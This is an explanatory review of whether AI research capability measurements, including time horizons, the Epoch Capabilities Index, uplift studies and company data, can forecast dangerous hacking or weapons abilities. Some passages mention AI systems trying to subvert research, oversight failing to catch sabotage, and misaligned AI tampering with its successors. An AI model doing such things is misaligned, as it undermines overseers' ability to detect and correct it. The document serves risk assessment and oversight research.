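# AI research capability measurements as early warning of wider risk

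## What is measured and what counts as early warning

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write code for experiments, run the experiments and sort through the results. An AI research measurement is any figure for how well AI does this work, or for how much it speeds the work up. Both the companies and outside evaluators produce these figures. The best-known outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

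Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automating AI research could hasten the arrival of destructive capabilities, including ones related to weapons of mass destruction. If so, a rise in AI systems' ability to do AI research might give governments and companies early warning of risks in hacking or biology, while they still have time to prepare. This is a claim about what the measurements predict, so it can be tested like any other forecast.

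### Three families of measurement

Task scores are the most common kind of measurement. A model works alone on a fixed set of machine learning or software engineering tasks, and a program marks the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes RE-Bench as seven open-ended machine learning engineering problems that should each take a human expert about eight hours. MLE-bench uses data science competitions from the website Kaggle, and in PaperBench the model has to replicate published research papers.

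Such scores have several weaknesses. Chan and colleagues point out that real research has vaguer goals and messier feedback than any benchmark. Test material from public sources may turn up in a model's training data. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Over time, tests can become saturated, with models scoring so high that the tests no longer separate them. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, saturated all of the company's own hacking tests.

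Existing benchmarks also cover only part of the work of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025. They arrange this work as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for having ideas or setting strategy.

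An uplift study compares people's work with and without AI help. In the best-known one, METR gave experienced open-source developers real tasks from their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use the tools of early 2025. Toner and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that AI can slow developers down in some cases. The tools have changed so much that the number is mostly of historical interest, but the design remains the model for this kind of study. Chan and colleagues would add a third arm in which AI works alone, since AI that beats mixed teams of humans and AI has more potential to automate the work. Such trials cost far more than a benchmark run because they require recruiting and paying skilled people.

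The third family is internal data, meaning a company's own figures on staff speed-up, code output, AI use and model progress. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR access to such figures for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). The current pace of progress divided by an earlier pace is called the acceleration factor. It differs from the labour speed-up, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI. A researcher who writes code five times faster does not make the company's models improve five times faster, because experiments still take time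 to run. Outsiders can seldom check internal data, and in this case Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks do not combine into an overall measure of what a model can do. Kwa and colleagues therefore proposed measuring a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

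They assembled 170 tasks, which took people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password is at the short end. A typical eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and 13 AI models attempted them too. For each model, the researchers then fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length *t*:

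P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The steepness β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. Kwa and colleagues also found that horizons at 80% reliability were roughly one-fifth as long as those at 50%. That ratio determines β and implies that a model has a little over a one-in-three chance at a task twice as long as its horizon, and about a one-in-eight chance at a task ten times as long.

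In early 2025 the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks near that length, it always solved about a third, always failed about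 a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project. When METR tried the method on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

Equal multiples of task time can also represent unequal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model in the 2-to-30-minute range can gain a lot of horizon from a small gain in ability, which could be mistaken for a speed-up.

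### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score estimated from many benchmarks of differing difficulty. The ECI measures general capability rather than AI research specifically, but its slope over time shows how fast AI is progressing. If AI were speeding up its own development, one would expect the slope to steepen.

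Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The score of model *m* on benchmark *b* depends on three quantities:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise on either side of that point. A computer estimates these three unobserved quantities by searching for the values that best reproduce all the scores, which in the 2025 paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so one can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common.

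Epoch AI still uses this formula, though its fitting method now also gives an uncertainty range for each model. Its worked example compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a shallow slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a steep one of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The same formula gives about 80% on WeirdML and 97% on ARC-AGI at 162, roughly where Epoch AI places Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model of June 2026. At that level, ARC-AGI can barely distinguish one strong model from another, while WeirdML still has some room to do so.

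The scale is arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimated that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which includes unreleased models.

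Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is a simplification. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Highly specialised models are more worrying for anyone who wants warning of a particular danger. They can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field, so a model built for little besides hacking might go almost unnoticed.

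### Predictive validity

A benchmark made of machine learning problems is obviously related to machine learning research, but judging it by its contents establishes little else. Psychologists also ask about construct validity, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines as whether a measurement accurately reflects what it is supposed to measure. Kearns observes that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics and care little about its score on any particular mathematics test.

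Early warning also requires predictive validity, which is how well a measurement taken now forecasts a separate outcome observed later. A test could measure AI research ability perfectly and still be no help in predicting when models will become dangerous hackers.

Correlation alone cannot show that research benchmarks predict dangerous abilities, because nearly every AI ability has been rising. Suppose the best score on a research benchmark rises 3 points every month and the best score on a hacking benchmark rises 2. The two scores correlate perfectly, but the date alone would predict the hacking score just as well as the research score does.

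So the test has to be stricter: does the measurement forecast a later danger better than the calendar date does, or the danger's own past trend? In symbols, let *y* be a measure of the danger, *x* the AI research measurement, and *k* the number of months ahead:

*y*(t + k) = a + b·t + c·*y*(t) + d·*x*(t) + error

The test is to fit the equation to past models twice, with and without the term in *x*, and check both versions against models released later. If the version with *x* makes smaller errors, the measurement improves the prediction. (This is close to what economists call Granger causality.) The test depends on departures from trend. If research scores repeatedly jump above trend about six months before hacking scores do, then a jump in research scores is a warning of a jump in hacking scores.

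The test has few data points, because only a handful of models advance the frontier each year. The outcome is also usually a stand-in, such as a score on hacking exercises, because real catastrophes are too rare to fit a curve to. Where nobody has measured the danger directly, there is no past trend to compare with. In that case, an AI research measurement could be worth having even if its forecasts are mediocre, though they would still need to be more accurate than forecasts based on the date alone.

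### Two routes from research ability to other dangers

There are two main reasons to expect a measurement of AI research ability to count as early warning. The first is that research ability and hacking ability may share causes. More computing power, better data and better training methods may raise both together, in which case measuring one also indicates the other. A later section covers how closely scores in different fields move together.

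Even if research and hacking ability share a cause, a research score gives early warning of hacking only if research ability comes first or evaluators can measure it sooner. If both abilities arrive in the same month, the research score only confirms what a hacking test would have found. METR's time horizon tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so time horizons and hacking scores agree partly because both include hacking-related tasks.

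In the second route, AI that does AI research speeds up all later progress, so dangerous abilities arrive earlier, along with all the others. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that progress that would take many years at the current rate will happen within months.

This route works only if two links hold. The first is that measured research ability turns into faster AI progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this link into stages. A higher ECI gives a company more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which raises the ECI further. The chain can weaken at any stage. For example, plentiful AI labour is of limited use if testing every idea means waiting for computing power.

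Second, faster AI progress has to carry over to the dangerous field. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about whether it would. Some found it self-evident that AI good enough to do AI research would be good at many other things, while others expected each new field to need its own costly data and adaptation. The answer may well vary by field. A model can practise hacking entirely on computers, whereas much of biology happens in a laboratory, where the work is harder to speed up.

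The two routes require different evidence. If the cause is shared, research and hacking scores should rise together even at a company whose staff never use AI, so task scores are the natural measure. The second route depends on AI doing the work, so uplift studies and internal data are more directly relevant. A company could have a strong research model and still get no faster because nobody had yet changed how the work was organised.

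### Which measures lead and which trail

A leading indicator moves before the thing it tracks, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a trailing indicator moves after it. These labels mean little unless the thing being tracked is specified, and discussions of AI research often omit it.

Chan and colleagues call capability tests leading indicators of whether AI could automate AI research. Toner and colleagues agree about benchmarks, on the ground that a model must have an ability before anyone can adopt it. They expect information about how companies use AI to trail, though it has the merit of reflecting real work. Their table of indicators comes to this:

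| Category | Examples | Expected timing | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI abilities | Long tasks; messy tasks; picking up new facts and skills on the fly | May lead | Hard to turn into tests; no direct measure of automation |
| AI research benchmarks | Engineering; experiments; ideas; strategy and leadership | May lead | Unlike real use; hard to build for ideas and strategy |
| Signs inside companies | Spending; hiring; size and type of tasks given to AI; gap between internal and released models; pace of AI progress; researchers' impressions | May trail | Hard to collect consistently; may reveal company secrets |

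They mark three items as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: performance on long tasks, the pace of AI progress, and researchers' impressions. They think benchmarks for ideas and strategy may change little until shortly before full automation, which would make them poor leading indicators. Hiring could change even later, since a company may sideline its researchers well before it stops employing them.

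Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics. Five come from experiments: AI scores on research tasks, comparisons of AI with humans and mixed teams, tests of whether oversight catches sabotage, tests for misaligned behaviour, and gains in computing efficiency. Two come from surveys, on staff productivity and on AI's part in high-stakes decisions. Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how many defects in AI-generated work go undetected, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The last four describe the organisation: researcher headcount, the distribution of computing power, computing's share of research spending, and lists of what AI may do without human approval.

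These metrics track automation, AI progress and oversight, and none directly measures hacking or weapons ability. When either group says that benchmarks lead, it means that they lead the automation of AI research. A measure that trails automation can still give early warning of a later danger. For example, if a staff survey picks up a speed-up three months late, and the speed-up takes a year to produce a dangerous hacking model, the survey still gives nine months' notice of that model.

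### Research ability as a threshold

Several companies have written AI research ability into their safety frameworks, the documents that say which abilities call for stronger precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at the point where a model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI says that at this level new abilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight can identify them. It defines the threshold by either a leading indicator, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a lagging indicator, a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September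 2025) makes a similar division. One level applies once a model's use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another once a model could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep separate thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so neither relies on AI research ability alone to warn of those.

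## The main views on what these measurements can warn of

Companies that keep separate thresholds for hacking and weapons evidently do not trust measurements of AI research ability to replace measurements of other dangers. People disagree about how far they can. The broad view is that a jump in AI research ability, or in the pace of progress, warns of danger in general, including dangers nobody has thought to test for. The narrow view is that it warns of little beyond more automation inside AI companies. The direct-testing view is that AI research ability rises at about the same time as the dangerous abilities, so testing for each danger directly is more informative.

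### The broad view

Davidson made the fullest case for the broad view in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a September 2023 talk. He argued that progress might speed up at the worst possible moment, because AI that can do all of an AI researcher's work would probably arrive at about the same time as extremely dangerous abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapon. Existing methods of controlling AI might also stop working around then. He thought it hard to predict which dangerous abilities a given model would have, but expected more capable models to be more dangerous in general. For example, someone planning a biological attack would rather have help from Claude 2 than from Claude 1. If he is right, a measure of how fast capability is growing gives some information about danger, even when nobody can identify the specific threat.

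Davidson focused on software progress, which covers every improvement that does not come from more computing power, including better training algorithms, data, prompts and scaffolds. Epoch AI estimated that training algorithms had been getting about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Ten years of progress at that rate in a single year would be a 10,000-fold gain, which he likened to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4. He called this a real possibility but took the objections seriously, especially the objection that experiments take time to run.

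Another objection is that discoveries get harder to find. He answered it with a toy example in which one AI worker needs three months to write the three papers that double its own efficiency. If the next doubling takes four papers, what are now two workers finish in two months and progress speeds up, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. So diminishing returns prevent runaway progress only if each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the one before. Data on image recognition algorithms put the real figure close to twice the effort.

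### Davidson's warning signs

Davidson's later research note, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as rough, turns the argument into a rule that a company could adopt. He sets the danger level at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the computing power the company needs to train a model of a given ability had been halving every 12 months, it would halve every four months at the danger level, an eightfold reduction in a year. He estimates that this would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks.

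The warning sign is a doubling of the pace of software progress, with AI plausibly the reason. A company reaches this threshold when it makes three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 rate, in 18 months or less. The company in the example would see its training requirements fall eightfold in 18 months instead of three years. Davidson wants companies to check every two months. He asks for three years' worth of progress so that a lucky run of discoveries is less likely to trigger the rule. If trials and staff surveys make it highly likely that AI is responsible, he accepts one year's progress in six months, because luck is then less of a concern.

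A company that meets the rule's condition should pause development unless it already has strong protections. These include security that could keep out a well-resourced state, safeguards against misaligned AI tampering with its successors, and outside approval for high-stakes decisions.

Davidson acknowledges that the rule fails if progress accelerates abruptly, because little time then passes between a doubling and a tripling. The 18-month window adds to the problem. If the pace triples overnight, then *m* months later the last 18 months contain 3*m* + (18 − *m*) months' worth of progress at the old pace. That total reaches 36, double the old amount, when *m* is 9, so the company meets the rule nine months after reaching the danger level. With a six-month window, the delay is three months. If the pace instead climbs smoothly, doubling every two years, the 18-month version gives about five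 months' notice.

He proposes a back-up test for sudden jumps, which checks whether a model can do AI research tasks by itself. A company might choose ten tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them will not speed up progress much. The test need not measure the speed-up, but it must be easy enough that a model that fails it could not plausibly triple the pace. False alarms are therefore likely, because a model may well pass without speeding up progress at all. If a model passes, the company could pause, give it to a few employees and run a trial to see how much it helps. If the company decides to carry on, it should reconsider every month for six months and set a new test for when to stop.

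This is the most concrete proposal for turning AI research measurements into a warning, though its numbers are judgement calls. METR's 2026 estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled does not show that the company has met the rule, because METR used a later comparison period and did not isolate software progress. The rule also defines its danger level as a pace of progress. Davidson argues that some of the most extreme risks, such as AI that far outdoes human experts at hacking or persuasion, may arise only after AI has greatly accelerated its own development. But a model could enable a very damaging cyberattack well before then, and the rule would give no warning of it.

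### AI research as a preview of other research

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) proposes a set of tripwires, meaning abilities that should oblige a developer to have strong protections in place. One of them is the ability to do AI research. He worries about a feedback loop in AI research, because the top teams have at most a few hundred researchers each and AI could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands. He also thinks that AI research ability could be an early indicator of research ability in general.

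He gives several reasons to expect it first. Developers are especially likely to train their models for AI research. Its experiments give results quickly, and little of it requires anyone to be physically present. It may also be easier to test than other kinds of research. For these reasons he would give such tests priority even if the feedback loop posed no risk at all. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

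Google DeepMind has described the danger in similarly general terms. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's concern that faster AI progress could result in the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". This wording covers powerful models whatever their particular capabilities.

People who take the feedback loop seriously disagree about which measurement to watch. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* presents RE-Bench as an early warning sign because its tidy problems are so far from real research that a model should solve them long before it can replace a researcher. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, distrusts benchmarks because of this gap. She thinks they overstate how much real work a model can automate, and that the best signal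 is observed productivity, above all inside AI companies.

Cotra would ask what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, and how much authority companies give AI over higher-level decisions. She would also have companies publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, because a company that reports only when it releases a product could have a much stronger model in-house. Her preferred signal, observed productivity, comes later than a benchmark score. A summary of the same interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, notes that productivity gains may not become visible before it is too late. An easy test gives more notice than observed productivity, but also more false alarms.

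### What forecasters made of a threefold acceleration

If the broad view is right, news of a large acceleration should make people expect more catastrophes. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert forecasts, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) about this. Five of the 8 experts had a relevant higher degree or had done machine learning research.

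The survey defined acceleration in terms of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, training a model with twice the computing power, on algorithms that need half as much for the same result, is a fourfold gain. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

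That is a higher threshold than Davidson's danger level, which concerns software alone. In his 2023 talk, Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of recent progress. By that estimate, if computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software progress would have to become five times as fast for total progress to triple. The participants expected little acceleration in physical computing power.

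| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration by 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outdoes human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events for society | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

Success on month-long projects brought the two groups' forecasts closer together, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs. Beating humans at RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have given either group little warning, even if the test is a good one, because many participants already expected models to saturate it by 2027. If a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group's forecasts would have risen above 50%, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

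The extreme events included world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Both groups gave them significantly higher odds if progress became three or ten times as fast. The relative increases were similar, so the groups' estimates, which had started far apart, stayed far apart. For example, a doubling would take an expert from 18% to 36% and a superforecaster from 0.5% to 1%. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, which they expected to transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on that, and pointed to technical barriers, physical barriers and human intervention.

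Both groups treated acceleration as a warning, which weakly supports the broad view. The support is weak because it rests on 18 people's opinions about hypothetical events, and METR cautions that some of the medians are fragile. The opinions also don't show whether acceleration leads to hacking or weapons ability in particular.

Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to think the pilot's estimates of acceleration were too low, but it does little to settle who was right about the extreme events.

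### The narrow view

Some CSET workshop participants expected each new field to need its own data and adaptation, a view similar to the superforecasters' doubts about physical barriers. Toner and colleagues report the argument without naming its supporters. According to this argument, a system that automates AI research has to write code, process data, run experiments, find better algorithms and manage computing resources, while biomedicine, manufacturing, running a company and manipulating people require other abilities.

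AI companies have an advantage in their own field because they can record how their researchers work. They lack similar data about other industries. OpenAI employs engineers who work alongside its customers, and they worked directly with farmers in Iowa on a project with the tractor maker John Deere. Toner and colleagues call this need for data specific to a real-world task the problem of last-mile data. They think a company could conceivably automate AI research fully and still lack the data to use the resulting systems elsewhere.

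How much this matters depends on sample efficiency, which is how well a system learns a new task from limited data. A model that needs a million examples can excel at AI research, where the company can produce that many, and remain poor at a job for which only a few hundred exist. But automated AI research might improve sample efficiency, which would remove the obstacle that the narrow view relies on. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest measuring whether sample efficiency rises as AI research becomes more automated.

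Many fields also depend on serial experimentation, in which the result of one experiment determines what to try next. A project with 20 rounds, each needing two weeks of thinking and two weeks in the laboratory, takes 80 weeks. An AI that thinks instantly cuts this to 40 weeks, and no further improvement in its thinking will shorten it. Adding laboratories won't help either if each round has to wait for the last. Simulation can avoid this limit in some fields, as it already does for many robotics tasks, and automated laboratories can shorten each round. Nobody yet knows how much either will help in most fields.

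If the narrow view is right, large effects outside AI companies will lag behind automation inside them. AI research measurements could then provide useful warning, because they would rise first and governments would have the length of the lag to respond. But the lag might be two years in one field and fifteen in another, and the measurements would not show how long it would be in any given field.

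The narrow view fits laboratory biology well but hacking poorly, because hacking, like AI research, happens on computers. The workshop participants were also discussing large effects on the world in general, such as progress in energy or manufacturing, which require a system to work reliably in many places, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

### The direct-testing view

If research and hacking ability improve together, a research score adds nothing to what a hacking test would find, and the money would be better spent on improving hacking tests. This view is inferred more from how people test models than from the arguments of well-known defenders.

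Testing each ability separately is a widespread practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists AI research as one of several abilities to assess, along with manipulation, deception, and knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not use AI research as a substitute for testing the others.

Karnofsky's choices support the same view, even though he makes one of the best cases for AI research as an early indicator. He left out some tripwires because others seemed to give adequate early warning of them. For now he uses AI research as a proxy for research in other fields, such as robotics and surveillance. But he keeps two tripwires for chemical and biological weapons, two for hacking and one for persuasion. These abilities might well become dangerous before AI can automate AI research, in which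 case an AI research tripwire would be triggered too late.

For each tripwire he describes a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. To test for help with weapons, people without expertise could attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps in making a weapon, with some people using AI and others working without it. To test for hacking, operators typical of a mid-sized state programme could use AI to attempt difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to it. To test for persuasion, specialists could try to change people's votes more cheaply than existing methods do.

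These direct tests are slow and expensive, but they can guide the design of cheaper ones. If making a weapon requires troubleshooting a certain laboratory procedure, a model that cannot troubleshoot it is not yet dangerous in that way. If a model passes a cheap test of that skill but fails the direct test, the developer is warned of that particular danger before it arrives.

A single figure for the pace of progress also does not show the order in which abilities arrive, though testing each ability separately can. Chan and colleagues argue that the order matters a great deal. If AI becomes good at forecasting attacks before it becomes good at helping people make weapons, faster progress could leave the world better defended. But it could leave the world less well defended if safety research turns out to be harder to automate than capabilities research, which they suspect may be the case because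 safety is harder to measure.

Direct tests can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but they can't show that it is unable to, because a model that fails might succeed with better tools or more effort. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) builds on this asymmetry with a mathematical model in which testing gives a lower bound on what frontier systems can do. The *Singapore Consensus* accepts that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability, and that people often discover unexpected abilities only after a system is in use. The broad view has most to offer for dangers that nobody has thought of, since nobody can test for those directly.

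Direct testers can also use the pace of progress to decide how often to test. A company that tests every six months and then triples its pace of progress would have to test every two months to see the same amount of change between tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes a dashboard that combines the two approaches. It would show the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete, companies' results on hacking and biological weapons thresholds, and how widely companies deploy autonomous agents.

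### Why new data may not end the argument

Toner and colleagues came away from the workshop doubtful that better data would settle the matter. The participants with strong opinions fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards extremely advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off. Each camp could explain why any contrary evidence was temporary.

In 2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. To people expecting slow progress, this was a sign of limited general intelligence. People expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer, and predict that performance would catch up once that software improved. Similarly, when AI automates a growing share of research tasks, people expecting fast progress see a process that will speed itself up. Those expecting slow progress can reply that AI is automating the tasks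 that are easiest to specify and mark, and that rapid progress on those only brings the next stall sooner.

These views rest on different assumptions about how research works. If AI can take over nearly every research task, each gain in productivity helps produce the next, though progress may still fizzle out if new results become too hard to find. If a few tasks remain hard to automate, they limit the overall speed, however fast the rest become. Research may also keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so that humans remain central even while progress is rapid. In their early stages, all of these scenarios can produce similar rises in benchmark scores.

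The camps at the workshop disagreed about the speed of AI progress, which is only part of the dispute between the broad and narrow views. But in the argument over transfer, each side can explain away unfavorable results in the same way. If an AI system that excels at AI research turns out to be a mediocre biologist, a supporter of the broad view can say that it lacks the right tools, while a supporter of the narrow view can say they predicted this all along. If it turns out to be an excellent biologist, a supporter of the narrow view can point to the biology data that the company bought.

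The remedy is for people to commit to predictions in advance. According to Mogensen and Stockton, Cotra is enthusiastic about a panel in which 100 to 200 experts and forecasters make detailed predictions about AI and explain the worldview behind them, so that others can check later who was right. Predictions about transfer would have to specify the field, the test, the date and how much extra training data the model may have had.

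### Four points on which the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions. The answers below are the ones that each view needs in order to hold up.

| Question | Broad view | Narrow view | Direct-testing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the measurements predict faster AI progress? | Yes | Perhaps | Makes little difference |
| Is progress general? | Yes | Only with new data and real-world trials | Largely |
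| Do AI research gains come first? | Yes | Yes, by a long and uncertain margin | No, they come at about the same time |
| Does enough warning time survive measurement error? | Yes | No, because the lag is too uncertain | No |

Davidson's argument depends most on whether the measurements predict faster progress. If they do not, the broad view could still hold in a weaker form, because research ability and hacking ability might share a cause.

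How general progress is depends on why different abilities have risen together so far. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives them all, while in a "contingent" world they have risen together only because companies have been improving many things at once. In a contingent world, a company that focused on AI research could make rapid gains there, and those gains would not be evidence of greater ability in biology.

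Karnofsky expects AI research ability to come early because developers want it, results come quickly and the work happens on computers. Two of these reasons apply equally to hacking. The order in which the two abilities have improved is documented, and it is probably the easiest of the four questions to check.

Finally, a real lead may be too short to use. Suppose research ability runs six months ahead of hacking ability, evaluators need two months to test a model and publish the result, and another two months pass before anyone can tell a jump from noise. That leaves two months of warning, or possibly none if the evaluators also gave the model too little time or computing power to show what it could do. Davidson's rule has the same problem. In the gradual case above, it gives five months' notice, so a company that needs a year to make its security strong enough to keep out a state would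 have to start seven months before the warning.

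## Whether task scores and measured speed-ups predict faster AI progress

All of these warning times are only useful if measurements of AI research capability are related to the pace of AI progress. A model with a high score might not speed up progress much, since it can pass a test with code that people then have to repair. A large speed-up among researchers might not make overall progress much faster either.

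### Scores on research tasks

Models now do well on tasks that resemble published research. For *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, leaving the rest of the software in place. An AI agent then has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beats the original code. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 managed this for 28 papers, two Gemini 4 models for 26 each and GPT-6 Astra for 22. With only 48 tasks, gaps that small could be luck. The overall level is more telling, since several models can now beat the original code for about half of these papers.

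Beating the authors in this way is still easier than writing the paper, because someone has already picked a problem worth solving, built the software around it and decided how to measure success. Kinniment and colleagues likewise found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where a program can check the answer. Neither result shows how much an AI company gains from using the models.

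### From passing tests to usable code

Part of the problem is that a program marks most of these tasks, and it checks only whether the code works. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early attempt to measure how much this misses. METR gave 18 tasks from its developer trial, all from two large open-source projects, to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. The agent could not see the tests that the projects' developers had written for each task. Its code passed all the tests for a task in 38% of attempts.

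METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Only four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core of the task wrong despite passing.

By a rough estimate, a submission that a reviewer would reject could still save two-thirds of the work, before counting the time spent reading it. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair a submission that had passed the tests, and the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks. The agent therefore contributed less than the test score implies, but more than a score based on merging alone would imply. METR also used a basic scaffold, and few projects are as strict as these two.

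METR (2026) followed this with a larger study in March, based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, and a 34% rate as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Their acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The agents had only one attempt at each change, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a first review.

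For a forecast, the size of this gap matters less than whether it changes. A forecaster could correct for a constant gap by subtracting 24 points from the test score. There is weak evidence that the gap is growing. METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, which would mean that benchmarks exaggerate the rate of improvement as well as the level of ability. But when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different now.

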